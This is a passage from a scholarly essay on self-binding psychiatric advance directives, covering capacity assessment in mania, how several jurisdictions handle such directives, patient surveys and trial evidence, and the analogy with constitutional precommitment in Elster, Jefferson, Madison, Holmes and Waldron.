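At least 13 professionals dealt with her during the crisis, and only two referred to the document when planning her treatment. Both belonged to a team with other psychiatrists who were already part of the project. The researchers chose her case partly because it was such a clear example of self-binding, so most directives may be even less likely to reach the people who are supposed to use them.

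### What clinicians test

Decision-making capacity concerns a particular decision at a particular time. Someone may be able to choose her lunch and unable to decide whether she needs to be in hospital. Under the Mental Capacity Act, a person lacks capacity if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to do any one of four things:

- understand the relevant information;
- retain it long enough to decide;
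- use or weigh it;
- communicate a decision.

Clinicians must start by assuming that the patient has capacity, and an unwise choice is not enough to show that she lacks it. American clinicians often use a slightly different list of abilities: understanding, appreciation, reasoning and expressing a choice. Appreciation, the ability to apply information to oneself, matters especially in mania.

Suppose a doctor tells P what admission would involve and what could happen without it, then asks him to explain this back in his own words. P may do so perfectly, and may add that manic people give away their belongings and that treatment can prevent it. But when the doctor asks what this means for him, P replies that it means nothing, because he isn't manic. He has understood and remembered everything but can't apply it to his own situation. An assessor could conclude from this that he lacks capacity,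 without relying on his refusal.

Gergel and Owen report that loss of capacity in mania is closely associated with loss of appreciation and of insight into being ill. Among patients in general hospitals, loss of capacity more often involves problems with ordinary cognitive abilities. A manic patient's quick and fluent answers are therefore poor evidence that she can decide about her treatment.

They also cite a study in which 97 percent of people admitted to a psychiatric ward with mania had impaired capacity. Patients often regained it within about a month. But the study assessed people at admission, and P complains that his admissions come too late. The figure does not measure how many people have lost capacity two or three weeks earlier, when only the signs on P's list are visible.

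Assessors agree well with one another when they use a structured interview, but they may all be applying a test that misses something. Standing and Lawlor imagine Ulysses passing such a test at the mast. He grants that everyone who tried to reach the Sirens has died, says he accepts the risk, and adds that he can think of no better death. He can understand the danger, reason about it and tell his crew what he wants. An assessor might still fail him if she judged that the song had left him unable to give any weight to getting home. But his answers alone may not show whether he is unable to weigh it or has decided to give it little weight.

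### Too late or too soon

The hardest part of drafting a directive is choosing its trigger. If staff have to wait until P has lost capacity, he may already have let strangers into his flat. By then they may also have grounds to detain him under ordinary law, so his directive adds little beyond his choice of drugs. If they act earlier, they may be forcing treatment on a man who can still decide for himself. Gallagher, whom Gergel and Owen quote, thought in 1998 that a Ulysses clause had to allow treatment even then.

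Gergel and Owen disagree, and in their scheme the signs on P's list only trigger an assessment. The team first offers P the treatment he and his clinician agreed on. If he refuses, assessors examine his capacity at once and must take the directive into account. They compare what he says now with his values and behaviour over many years, so a sudden indifference to his belongings can be evidence that he lacks capacity even if his reasoning sounds coherent. If they find that he has lost capacity, staff treat him as the directive requests, unless new clinical information justifies a change. A court or tribunal oversees the treatment, and someone has to account for it if the team ignores the directive.

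This would probably get P assessed sooner, and the directive would give the assessor a reason to look past P's apparent self-control.

The scheme has a weakness, however, because P can revoke the directive whenever he has capacity. Suppose he passes the assessment on Tuesday, early in an episode, revokes the directive that afternoon and loses capacity the following week. He would then have no directive when he needed it. Assessors could prevent this by giving his warning signs more weight, but the more weight they give them, the closer they come to treating him on the basis of those signs alone. Gergel and Owen acknowledge that their directive would lower the threshold for considering coercion.

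Jessica's case doesn't settle the matter, because she asked to be hospitalized only when she was severely manic, and by then she had probably lost capacity anyway.

An older Dutch directive shows the opposite risk. It authorised six weeks of compulsory detention and treatment for a woman with bipolar disorder if she showed at least two of eight signs. The signs included unusual spending, buying presents, inviting people to dinner and a "basic rejecting attitude". Someone preparing for Christmas might show two of them. Refusing treatment could perhaps count as a rejecting attitude, in which case her plea for release would help bring the directive into force. Gergel and Owen object that such signs overlap too much with normal behaviour for anyone to rely on them without assessing capacity.

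### Spiralling

Standing and Lawlor defend acting on a directive before the patient loses capacity, though not in response to just any sign. They divide an episodic illness into remission, spiralling and relapse. During spiralling, warning symptoms have returned but prompt treatment may still prevent a relapse. They borrow the example of Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia, who stays well for so long that she decides she no longer needs her medication. She becomes distrustful, then paranoid, and disappears. The police find her and take her to an emergency room, where treatment starts the cycle again.

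Many people whose mental state is deteriorating would still pass a capacity test. Standing and Lawlor reply that competence comes in degrees, and that the legal threshold is only one point on that scale. Lucy may be above the threshold both when she signs the directive and when she later refuses treatment, but be much less competent the second time. Doctors could compare her competence at the two times directly, or they could set a higher threshold for people who have signed a directive, since they signed because of what happened in earlier episodes.

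They compare Lucy with a man about to walk across a damaged bridge. Under soft paternalism, someone who can't shout a warning may hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage, but must let him go if he does. Likewise, staff who can't tell whether Lucy has changed her mind may treat her until she is stable, after which she can change or cancel her directive.

The comparison is a better argument for a short hold than for a course of treatment. The man on the bridge can answer within a minute, and holding his arm doesn't affect his answer. Lucy may have to take drugs for weeks before anyone accepts her answer, and the drugs may influence it.

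Standing and Lawlor also consider the objection that forcing treatment on Lucy would harm her, whereas leaving her alone would merely allow harm. They agree that doing harm is usually worse. But doctors have a duty of care toward a vulnerable patient who asked them in advance for help, so refusing it could amount to neglect. They concede that this argument alone would not settle the matter, since either choice would involve a wrong. They justify treatment by the severity of a relapse and the longer loss of freedom that may follow it.

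Standing and Lawlor make an exception for a genuine change of mind. In one version of their example, Jack makes an appointment with his psychiatrist, explains that he no longer wants forced treatment and cancels his contract. In another, the police have arrested Jack, a friend reports that he has stopped his medication, and he only now says that he doesn't need it. Standing and Lawlor would accept the cancellation in the first version and be suspicious in the second. They argue that someone who has really changed his mind would usually revise the contract beforehand, while spiralling tends to make people impulsive.

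For cases in between, they adopt a test from the philosopher Ryan Spellecy, who asks whether the patient has rationally reconsidered his plan. Assessors look for false beliefs, unsound reasoning and desires that clash with his long-term plans, but they don't judge whether his choice is wise. His psychiatrist and a third party should take part in the assessment.

Jack's appointment is good evidence that he has changed his mind, because it takes some planning and few people make one on impulse. The lack of an appointment is weaker evidence that he hasn't, since he may have changed his mind last month and not got round to calling, or lost touch with services he disliked. The rule that he can revoke the contract only when he is neither incompetent nor spiralling is also circular, because altered priorities count as a sign of spiralling but may also come with a genuine change of mind. Standing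 and Lawlor admit that some people would be treated against a genuine change of mind, but they think the chance is small enough to accept.

They would reduce it by limiting who can sign and what the contract can contain. The patient should start the process herself, should have relapsed before and should agree only to treatment that has already worked for her. The contract needs a time limit, regular review and approval by a medical-legal body. They would also let her name conditions for an override, such as staff needing to use more physical restraint than she is willing to accept, following Dresser's suggestion about advance directives.

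### Who decides under the law?

The Netherlands was the first European country to pass a law on self-binding directives, and the law took effect in 2008. Patients' organisations had asked for one because earlier reforms had made it hard to get compulsory treatment before someone was in immediate danger. The Dutch article *Ulysses contracts in psychiatry* set out ten basic requirements for an agreement that would apply even when a patient did not meet the legal test of dangerousness. Few people used the 2008 scheme, and Gergel and Owen blame its elaborate safeguards.

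Since 2020, the Dutch compulsory mental health care act (Wvggz) has governed self-binding declarations. A person aged sixteen or over draws one up with the clinician responsible for her care, and an independent doctor or other approved expert certifies that she can reasonably weigh her interests. The declaration must state the circumstances that call for compulsory care, the kinds of care allowed, their maximum duration, the conditions for ending them, and how long the declaration remains valid.

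When those circumstances arise, her clinician can't enforce the directive alone. A psychiatrist who has not treated her for at least a year examines her, a public prosecutor decides whether to apply for a care order, and a judge decides whether to grant it. The ordinary criteria for compulsory care also apply, including serious harm resulting from the disorder. The act's definition of harm covers serious financial damage, so an emptied flat like P's might qualify. But the prosecutor has up to four weeks to decide, which is most of the time P hoped to save. A draft amendment that the Dutch government put out for consultation would shorten the procedure and let care begin once the prosecutor has applied to the judge.

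A Dutch patient can revoke her declaration, but the rules for making one also apply to revoking it. Read literally, they require a new certificate of capacity and the signatures of her clinician and the hospital's medical director. This prevents P's Tuesday-afternoon revocation, but it also means that a competent patient can't revoke her declaration without the cooperation of the people who would enforce it.

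Ontario lets people bind themselves through an ordinary power of attorney for personal care, under the Substitute Decisions Act 1992. The signer can authorise her attorney, usually a relative or friend, to use necessary and reasonable force to take her to hospital and keep her there for treatment. She can also waive her right to ask a tribunal to review a finding that she is incapable. These clauses take effect only if she states that she understands them and an assessor confirms her capacity within 30 days of signing. She can revoke the document only if an assessor has found her capable within the previous 30 days.

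In Washington State, a person can make a mental health advance directive that she cannot revoke while incapacitated. If she then refuses the admission she agreed to, a clinician at the hospital and a second professional must find that she lacks capacity, and the hospital must also find that no less restrictive setting will do. She can ask a court to release her. The hospital can hold her under the directive for at most fourteen days, after which it needs her fresh consent or an ordinary commitment order. Gergel and Owen think Washington's definition of capacity is poorly suited to mania because it focuses on cognitive understanding. P could probably explain the treatment well enough to be judged capable.

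The Mental Health Act 2025 introduces advance choice documents in England and Wales. Health services will have to tell patients about these documents and help them write one, and clinicians will have to consider the wishes recorded there. The act won't oblige anyone to admit or treat a patient who requested it in advance. Gergel, whose team advised the government on the reforms, hoped that patients could still use the documents for self-binding by requesting treatment and describing their own signs of illness. The act received royal assent on 30 October 2025, but ministers have to bring the provisions on these documents into force by regulations, and the government planned to phase in the reforms over about a decade.

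| Law | Who triggers it? | Who can override it? | How can the patient revoke it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Clinicians and a prosecutor apply; a judge decides | The prosecutor or the judge | By repeating the formalities, including certification of capacity |
| Ontario | A finding of incapacity, after which the attorney consents | A practitioner who finds the patient capable | With an assessor's recent finding that she is capable |
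| Washington | Two professionals who find incapacity | Professionals who find capacity, or a court | While she has capacity, or later if the directive permits it |
| England and Wales | Clinicians using ordinary detention powers | The same clinicians, who need only consider it | Its requests bind nobody, and her later wishes also count |

Ontario and Washington both require the patient to be incapable, but where ordinary commitment requires danger, a directive can still get her into hospital before she becomes dangerous. It would add less where doctors can already detain someone for the sake of her health, as they can under England's 1983 act. The 2025 act tightens those criteria by requiring a risk of serious harm and making clinicians consider how soon it would occur. Once that change takes effect, early admission may become harder for someone like P, and his document won't be able to get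 him admitted if he doesn't meet the new criteria.

### The objection from disability rights

Under Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. The committee that monitors the treaty concluded in 2014 that states must stop taking decisions away from people because they fail a test of mental capacity. Gergel reports that the committee also regards all involuntary psychiatric treatment as a human rights violation. On this reading, even a careful assessment of P would be wrong, because it would treat his disability as a reason to dismiss what he wants.

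Gergel and Owen reply that someone who loses the ability to make a treatment decision is still a person with rights. Drunkenness and physical illness can also remove that ability temporarily. P keeps his rights during an episode, including the protection of courts and tribunals, and the directive gives him some control over what happens to him. They argue that refusing, in the name of autonomy, to let him make a directive is self-defeating, since he knows his illness and has decided that early treatment is worth the coercion.

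This answers only part of the objection. Gergel and Owen use "legal capacity" to mean holding rights, but the committee also means the power to exercise them. P may keep all his rights and still be unable to leave the ward when he says he wants to. The directive he signed earlier may justify keeping him there, but only if it has authority over his present refusal, and the two sides disagree about whether it does.

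Most people can't sign a contract that lets others lock them up, as Schelling's guest at the weight-loss farm discovered. A law that offers such contracts only to psychiatric patients treats them unequally, giving them an extra freedom while they are well and exposing them to extra force when they are ill. Ontario partly avoids this problem because its power of attorney is open to people without a psychiatric diagnosis.

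The committee supports advance planning and holds that a person should choose when her directive takes effect, even if nobody has found that she lacks mental capacity. P could therefore have the early trigger he wants. Staff could come to his door as soon as he started preaching at the neighbours, but they would have to leave if he told them to.

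## What do patients say about self-binding directives, and do they help?

Many people with bipolar disorder want to be able to arrange involuntary treatment for themselves, although the UN committee, speaking on behalf of disabled people, objects to it. The largest study of their views is a survey that researchers at King's College London ran in late 2017. The charity Bipolar UK sent it to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. The researchers asked whether it was a good idea for people to have their advance care plans respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder in the final sample, 719 (77 percent) said yes, 90 (10 percent) said no and nearly all the rest were undecided.

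The survey then asked people to explain their views. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* covers the 565 written answers that were clear enough to use. Of these, 463 (82 percent) were in favour, 37 (7 percent) were unsure and 65 (12 percent) were against. The share in favour is higher than in the full survey mainly because few of the undecided people wrote anything.

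### Distorted thinking, or a valid state of mind

Of the 463 supporters, 411 explained their support by saying that illness distorts their thinking. They generally described a definite shift, after which they could no longer make good decisions about treatment. One person often came out of an episode grateful to be alive, but in the next episode the same suicidal plans returned and felt like "my true desires". This resembles Holton's judgment shift. Far fewer supporters mentioned practical benefits or greater autonomy. One who did had given staff permission to detain them, and wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

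About half of the 65 opponents had practical worries, such as changing their minds while well and forgetting to update the document. Twenty-six believed their thinking during an episode was still valid, and the same number objected that overruling it would be disrespectful or violate their rights. One person enjoyed being manic, got a lot done in that state and did far more damage when depressed, but expected psychiatrists to press for treatment of both. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human." A few opponents instead trusted doctors to treat the symptoms in front of them and didn't want "some guess made the previous year" to get in the way.

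Most respondents seemed to assume that staff would override a refusal only after the patient had lost capacity, and only 12 worried about how staff would confirm that loss. The researchers take this as some reassurance about using directives early. But the question referred to "an episode of illness", so many people were probably imagining a severe one. The survey didn't ask about the weeks before a severe episode, which are when P has difficulty and may still have capacity.

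The question also didn't mention hospital or force, so the 77 percent supported a broader idea than compulsory treatment on request. Someone could have said yes because she wanted staff to respect her refusal of a particular drug. The question began, "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea". The researchers chose this wording to encourage critical thinking, but it may also have encouraged agreement.

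### Who answered

Only 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey, even counting carers, who had their own version. People who join a charity's mailing list and finish a questionnaire about advance planning are probably more interested in it than most patients. The 719 supporters are less than 4 percent of the list, and the views of those who didn't reply are unknown.

The people who gave written answers were mostly white British, female and well educated. Only six described themselves as Black British, Black Caribbean or Black African. That is a serious gap because Black people experience disproportionate coercion in the mental health system, as Bipolar UK's *Do people with bipolar want to request enforced treatment in advance* (2025) notes. Its author, Gergel, led the survey analysis and has used such a directive herself. She concludes that services should offer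 these directives but never impose them.

Of the respondents who gave reasons, 62 percent had been in hospital for their mental health, and 34 percent had been detained there. Thirty-six percent of supporters had experienced detention, compared with 25 percent of opponents, so inexperience doesn't explain the support. Ordinary advance directives are also popular. In 18 of the 23 studies that *Mental Health Service Users' Perspectives on Psychiatric Advance Directives* covers, more than 60 percent of patients endorsed them. The self-binding survey is good evidence that a sizeable group of patients wants self-binding, but it can't show what share of all patients do.

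### What the scholars feared and what the interviews found

Researchers from King's and Ruhr University Bochum in Germany compared these views with the academic debate. Their review, *Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023), counted the reasons discussed in 50 articles. The most common reason in favour was that directives promote autonomy (38 articles), and the most common reason against was that they diminish it (26 articles). The reviewers suggest that the two sides may mean different things by autonomy. Enforcing a directive can increase autonomy if the word means living by one's long-term plans, but reduces it if the word means being able to do what one wants at the moment. The counts cover only what scholars discuss, and just seven of the articles contained empirical evidence.

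The Bochum group and its partners also interviewed people who might use directives or have to enforce them. Its German study, *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, drew on 17 interviews with patients, relatives and professionals and a discussion among five researchers. Its participants had to imagine how enforcement would work, because German law doesn't provide for it. For the Dutch study, *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) interviewed seven patients, thirteen professionals and a policy expert. This study is more informative, because its participants had experience of directives that a court could enforce.

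One Dutch patient valued the directive because her behaviour never became dangerous enough for compulsory admission under the ordinary rules. A psychologist described a woman whose directive asked for medication as soon as possible. The longer she went without it, the longer she took to recover, sometimes twice as long.

Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023) compared the German and Dutch findings with those from Britain in a paper also called *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*. In all three countries, people shared philosophers' worry that relatives or doctors might pressure a patient while she was writing the directive, but they rarely raised the philosophers' other worry, that the earlier self has no authority over the later one. Their other concerns were mostly practical, such as whether anyone would find the document and whether a bed would be free.

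Van Melle and colleagues suggest that the fundamental objections don't apply in practice, but their interviews can't support that. They found their patients through clinicians who already worked with directives, and three of the seven patients worked as peer experts in mental health services. A patient who thought her earlier self had no right to bind her would be unlikely to have a directive.

Several of the group's recommendations address the risks that people named. Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages* recommends having a neutral party present when the patient writes the directive, storing it digitally and meeting after treatment to check whether staff followed it. The review adds capacity assessments both at signing and when staff want to use the directive, and an independent review that doesn't cause long delays. Van Melle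 and colleagues favour letting the patient's psychiatrist and a person she trusts apply jointly to a judge, with a decision within 24 hours. But the trusted person will often be a relative, who may be as exhausted as P's family. Having a neutral party present at the drafting stage can't prevent that relative from applying too soon.

### What the trials tested

No randomised trial has tested self-binding directives. The trials cited in their favour tested crisis plans and ordinary advance directives, in which patients state their wishes but don't tell staff to override a later refusal.

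The English trial CRIMSON tested joint crisis plans, which a patient writes with her clinical team and an independent facilitator. It compared people with psychosis who received a plan as well as usual care with people who received usual care alone. Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2010) had reason for optimism when they wrote the *CRIMSON* protocol, because a smaller trial had found that such plans reduced the use of compulsory powers. But the main results, published in the *Lancet* in 2013, showed no clear benefit. Among 569 participants, 18 percent of those offered a plan were detained over the next 18 months, compared with 20 percent of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

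A French trial had a better result. Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, randomised 394 people who had recently been hospitalised under compulsion and had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder. According to the trial's protocol, *Psychiatric advance directives for people living with schizophrenia, bipolar I disorders*, specially trained peer workers helped one group write a crisis plan and encouraged them to name a healthcare agent and share the plan with their psychiatrist. Over the following year, about 27 percent of that group had a compulsory admission, compared with 40 percent of the control group.

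Several things could explain the difference. The French participants were at higher risk, so there were more admissions to prevent. They also had help from someone with experience of mental illness. And CRIMSON relied on clinicians to take part in planning, which many did reluctantly.

Meta-analyses of the earlier trials by de Jong and colleagues (2016) and Molyneaux and colleagues (2019) found that crisis plans cut compulsory admissions by roughly a quarter. CRIMSON's results were too imprecise to rule out an effect of that size. But *Zero Tolerance for Coercion* cites another meta-analysis, by Barbui and colleagues, in which shared decision-making was only weakly associated with fewer compulsory admissions across six trials. That analysis grouped crisis plans with other forms of shared decision-making, which may have diluted their effect.

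These results are a good reason to help patients plan for a crisis, but they provide little evidence about self-binding clauses, which are for patients who still refuse help. A plan can prevent a compulsory admission by persuading the patient to accept help, without anyone overruling her. In the French trial, the total number of admissions did not differ significantly between the groups, so some people may have gone to hospital willingly instead of under compulsion. Similarly, the Dutch policy expert said some people found that merely having a self-binding directive gave them enough peace of mind to continue treatment at home.

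The trials also used a measure poorly suited to self-binding. *Effect of Crisis Plans on Admissions and Emergency Visits* (Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues, 2014), for example, tested whether patients with a plan had fewer admissions, voluntary or involuntary. But P wants to be admitted. Suppose that without a directive he would be detained in the fifth week of an episode and held for ten weeks, and with one he would be detained in the second week and held for four. The trial would record one compulsory admission either way and miss most of what he hoped to gain. If he would have avoided hospital altogether without the directive, his admission would count against it, perhaps rightly.

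More recent work hasn't filled the gap. *A crisis planning and monitoring intervention to reduce compulsory hospital readmissions* (Johnson, Birken and colleagues, 2024) describes a British feasibility trial, a small study to test whether a full trial is practical. It too aims to reduce compulsory readmissions. A case report on Jessica followed in 2026, but one patient's approval can't show how often others would regret their directives.

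### How a valid directive can fail

Few patients have a directive, even where the law provides for one. The Netherlands had allowed directives for more than a decade when van Melle and colleagues began looking for patients to interview, and despite great effort they found only seven. One was shocked to learn how long the option had existed without anyone telling her. Another had heard from psychiatrists that directives were a lot of work and didn't always succeed. Clinicians' reluctance can sustain itself, because courts that rarely see directives handle them slowly, and clinicians who have watched that happen don't recommend directives to other patients.

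Once someone has a directive, staff have to find it. One Dutch patient had asked for medication immediately on admission, but her outpatient team didn't tell the ward about her directive until a week later. Jessica's document was easier to find, since her family doctor and relatives also had copies and it was in a London-wide database. Yet it appeared in the notes of only two clinical meetings during her crisis, and in one Jessica had brought it up herself.

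Staff must also agree that the directive applies. One Dutch patient's sister rang to warn that the patient was becoming ill, and the team replied that they had seen her the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear the sister had been right. Another patient's directive allowed for "a bit of excitement", and she admitted it was hard to say where that ended and hypomania, a milder form of mania, began.

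Finally, treatment has to start in time. A nurse practitioner recalled a case in which everyone, including the court, agreed that treatment should start at once. Authorisation was supposed to take three days but took longer. A psychiatrist said that some people go "from zero to one hundred" so fast that staff have to use emergency powers anyway.

A directive can still fail often even if each of these steps usually succeeds. Suppose staff have an 80 percent chance of completing each step: finding the directive, agreeing that it applies and getting authorisation quickly enough. If the steps are independent, the directive works in only about half of crises (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Each failure may also reduce the patient's trust in the service. One Dutch patient had asked in his directive for biperiden to treat psychosis, but doctors normally use it for the side effects of antipsychotic drugs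 and didn't give it to him. He said that after twenty years he was done with psychiatrists. Whoever helped him write the directive should have told him that staff were unlikely to follow that instruction.

### How to test the binding itself

A trial of self-binding would need to give both groups the same facilitator, meetings and chance to record their treatment preferences. Only one group would also use their directives to ask staff to override a later refusal. If the control group received only usual care, as in CRIMSON and the French trial, nobody could tell whether a benefit came from the binding or the planning.

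The researchers should measure how soon treatment starts after the first warning signs, how long people stay in detention and how often they suffer the harms they wanted to avoid, such as losing a job or a home. They should also count the people whom staff treated even though an independent assessor thought they still had capacity. After recovery, they should ask everyone for their views, taking particular care to reach those who have left the service, who may be the angriest. Approval wouldn't prove that the coercion was right, for the reasons Schelling gave about Ahab's thanks, but widespread resentment would be strong evidence against these directives.

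The trial would have to be large. Suppose 400 people take part and 200 of them have the self-binding clause. If 40 percent of those 200 relapse within a year, and half of those who relapse refuse treatment, the clause matters for 40 people. If directives work in only half of crises, staff would enforce it for about 20. Researchers could learn about the effect of overriding a refusal only from those 20, so they would need to recruit many more people or first make the directives easier to find and use.

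It would also have to take place in a country where the clause changes what staff may do. In England the clause would only be a request. The Netherlands is a better candidate, especially if it adopts a faster procedure like the one van Melle and colleagues favour, but researchers there would first have to persuade many more patients and clinicians to write directives.

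## Does a constitution bind a people as Ulysses bound himself?

A self-binding directive at least binds the same patient who signed it, whereas a constitution also binds the people who voted against it and their descendants two centuries later. Even so, many writers have described constitutions as a nation's way of tying itself to the mast. Elster, in *Ulises revisitado*, traces the comparison to Spinoza, who likened Ulysses to kings who order their judges to make no exceptions, even for the king.

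### Elster's argument and his second thoughts

Elster made the modern case in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). In outline:

1. A people that can decide anything by simple majority will sometimes act on a passing fear or enthusiasm and regret it.
2. In a calmer period, it can foresee this.
3. It can then put some decisions out of easy reach by listing rights, giving courts the power to enforce them and requiring a larger majority to change them.
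4. When a later majority runs into these limits, the courts that refuse it are carrying out the people's own considered will.

James Madison suggested at the Philadelphia convention of 1787 that democratic communities, like individuals, may know their own weakness and want friends to restrain them.

Elster took much of this back after his mentor, the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, commented on the book: "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) calls the remark too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He adds that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his crew's ears.

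The first French constitution shows what Seip meant. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and in September he ordered a regiment to march on Paris. In response, the assembly's constitution of 1791 barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature without its permission. Louis could veto laws but not the constitution itself, so the assembly was binding an opponent. Its members also hadn't been working in the calm that Elster's second step assumes.

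Elster also imagines an assembly in which 51 percent of the members favour strong property rights but fear that they will soon be outnumbered. They write those rights into the constitution by simple majority and require 67 percent to remove them, so 34 percent of a later assembly can block their removal. The 49 percent who voted no did not bind themselves, and if only property owners could elect the assembly, most of the population may have opposed the clause even when it was adopted.

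He was equally critical of one of his own earlier examples, periodic elections, which he had described as a way for voters to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness. He now says no electorate has ever done this. Voters more likely can't dismiss their representatives at will because politicians prefer it that way.

Another difference is that a person can use an outside enforcer, such as a bank with a locked account, while a society has none apart from bodies such as the International Monetary Fund. It is therefore doubtful that rules about amendment can restrain a determined people at all.

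Elster still thinks some constitution-makers bind themselves. Hungary's assembly of 1989–90 deliberately created a court that could strike down parliament's laws. Romania's 1991 assembly, by contrast, kept a way to set aside its court's decisions.

Stephen Holmes (2012), in *Constitutions and Constitutionalism*, finds a deeper fault in the comparison. Ulysses was already a captain with an obedient crew when he gave his order, whereas hundreds of thousands of farmers scattered along the Atlantic coast could not order anything together until they had rules for making decisions. But one of Holmes's examples counts against Seip. Governments often commit themselves to repaying their debts because lenders then charge them less interest. This is real self-binding, though, like the general's burned bridges, it is meant to influence other people.

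### May the dead govern the living?

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to Madison that "the earth belongs always to the living generation". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Each generation has the same right to govern itself as the one before it.
2. The dead have no rights over the living.
3. So a generation's laws have authority only while most of the people who made them are alive.

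Jefferson calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any moment would be dead in just under nineteen years. He concluded that every constitution and law should expire after nineteen years, and that enforcing one for longer was "an act of force, and not of right". He did not object to a generation binding itself, so he could have approved of Ulysses binding himself while denying that one generation may bind the next.

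Madison replied in February 1790 that the dead leave improvements as well as burdens, and that the living owe something in return for the improvements they enjoy. The debt from the War of Independence, for example, had paid for independence, which later Americans would value. He also expected that if all laws lapsed on a known date, property would lose value as the date approached and factions would fight over what came next.

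These are good reasons for a generation to keep the rules it inherits, but they don't show that it must, since people can be glad of a gift and still refuse the conditions attached to it. Madison's other argument is a stronger objection to Jefferson. Somebody who comes of age today never agreed that a majority could outvote her. If only actual agreement binds, no existing law binds her, and even Jefferson's nineteen-year limit would hold people to laws they never agreed to. Madison avoided this conclusion by inferring consent from the absence of open dissent. But silence is weak evidence of consent when the only alternatives are emigrating and campaigning for an amendment that a third of the legislature can block.

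Poland's constitution of 1791 provided for a special assembly to consider revising it every twenty-five years, but the constitution lasted only two years.

### Rules that make a choice possible

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, begins with a question from the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe, who asked why a nation that rests its laws on consent would commit itself to an old agreement that is deliberately hard to change. Holmes answers that some of a constitution's limits create the power they seem to restrict. He compares them to the rules of grammar, which restrict how a speaker can use words but also enable her to say something.

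Suppose a parliament passes a tax by 55 votes to 45, and the losers object that only a referendum can approve taxes. Without a settled rule, nobody can say whether the tax has passed. The losers of any vote could raise the same kind of objection. So people who want to make decisions together have a reason to make the procedure hard to change, even if none of them will ever panic.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks this changes the subject. *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (Kis, 2009) reports that he distinguishes precommitment from merely settling on a procedure in advance. A community that settles how to vote will accept any result, whereas Ulysses ruled out a particular one.

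Holmes's argument is still a good one for rules about elections and counting votes. It probably extends to political speech too, since people can't choose well between policies that nobody may criticise. But it doesn't apply to the property rights in Elster's example, because a parliament can function with a simple majority deciding about property. It also gives no special standing to the founders' procedure, since another settled procedure would have made decisions possible too.

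### Relapse or disagreement?

Waldron's main objection concerns the later majority's state of mind. It can be put like this:

1. The crew may ignore Ulysses because the song has made his judgment worse than it was when he gave his orders.
2. Later citizens who vote to limit a right have usually thought about it, and disagree in good faith about what it requires.
3. The founders disagreed too, and settled the matter by counting votes.
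4. So there is no reason to treat the founders' majority as the people's true voice and the later majority as a lapse.

A drunkard who relapses will usually regret it the next morning, but someone who believes that a law against racist abuse is compatible with free speech will still believe it then, and may have good arguments. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron 2006) therefore assumes a society whose members are committed to rights but disagree about them. Waldron adds, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, that calling someone a bearer of rights already expresses some confidence in her ability to think responsibly about them. It would be odd to give her rights for that reason and then treat her opinion of them as a lapse of judgment. When citizens disagree, a majority vote gives each person's view equal weight, which Waldron considers "a way of respecting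 persons" (quoted in Eisgruber 2002, *Democracy and Disagreement*).

Waldron's second objection is that Ulysses' men only had to carry out a precise order, whereas judges have to work out for themselves what a phrase such as "freedom of speech" forbids. The people they overrule may reasonably wonder whose decision it is. He thinks real panics pass quickly enough for a compulsory delay to deal with them.

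Kis accepts both differences from Ulysses but denies that they settle the matter. He argues that if they ruled out judicial review, they would also rule out elected parliaments. Like judges, members of parliament are a tiny fraction of the citizens, may disagree with the rest, and don't take precise orders from anyone. Rousseau concluded that a people with representatives is not free. Waldron wants to keep parliaments, so he can't rely on these two differences alone. He could answer that voters can remove a member of parliament at the next election but usually can't remove a judge. That difference is real, but it concerns control after the decision.

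Kis also argues that people can have reason to bind themselves even if they expect no lapse of judgment. One procedure may be more likely than another to produce correct decisions, just as a careful accountant does better when somebody else checks her sums. This argument would avoid insulting the later majority. But unlike accountants, who can check their answers, citizens who disagree about rights will also disagree about which decisions were correct, and so about which procedure has the better record.

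### Free speech in wartime

The First Amendment to the US constitution, ratified in 1791, forbids Congress to make any law abridging the freedom of speech. In 1917, soon after the country entered the First World War, Congress made it a crime to obstruct military recruitment. Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official in Philadelphia, helped send leaflets to drafted men urging them to oppose conscription. A jury convicted him, and in 1919 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the conviction. First Things' *The Harm Principle and the First Amendment* cites the case as an example of how much more willing the Court was then to allow restrictions on speech.

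On Elster's original view, this looks like the Sirens' song. The founding generation knew that frightened governments silence their critics, and it wrote "no law" into the First Amendment so that Congress would not weigh the question while afraid. Judges were supposed to enforce that limit, as the crew kept Ulysses tied to the mast. But the crew had wax in their ears, while the judges were living through the same war as everyone else, and they let Congress restrict speech.

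Waldron's view fits the same facts. A calm member of Congress could value free speech and still think that urging a conscript to resist is closer to helping him desert than to debating policy. Another could reply that no speech matters more than criticism of a war in which the voters are dying. They could have the same disagreement in peacetime, and looking to the founders wouldn't settle it. In 1798, seven years after the First Amendment took effect, Congress made it a crime to publish false and malicious attacks on the government. Supporters of the law said that freedom of the press meant only freedom from censorship before publication. Jefferson and Madison thought the law plainly unconstitutional. If the founding generation disagreed this much about what it had promised, later judges had no clear order to follow.

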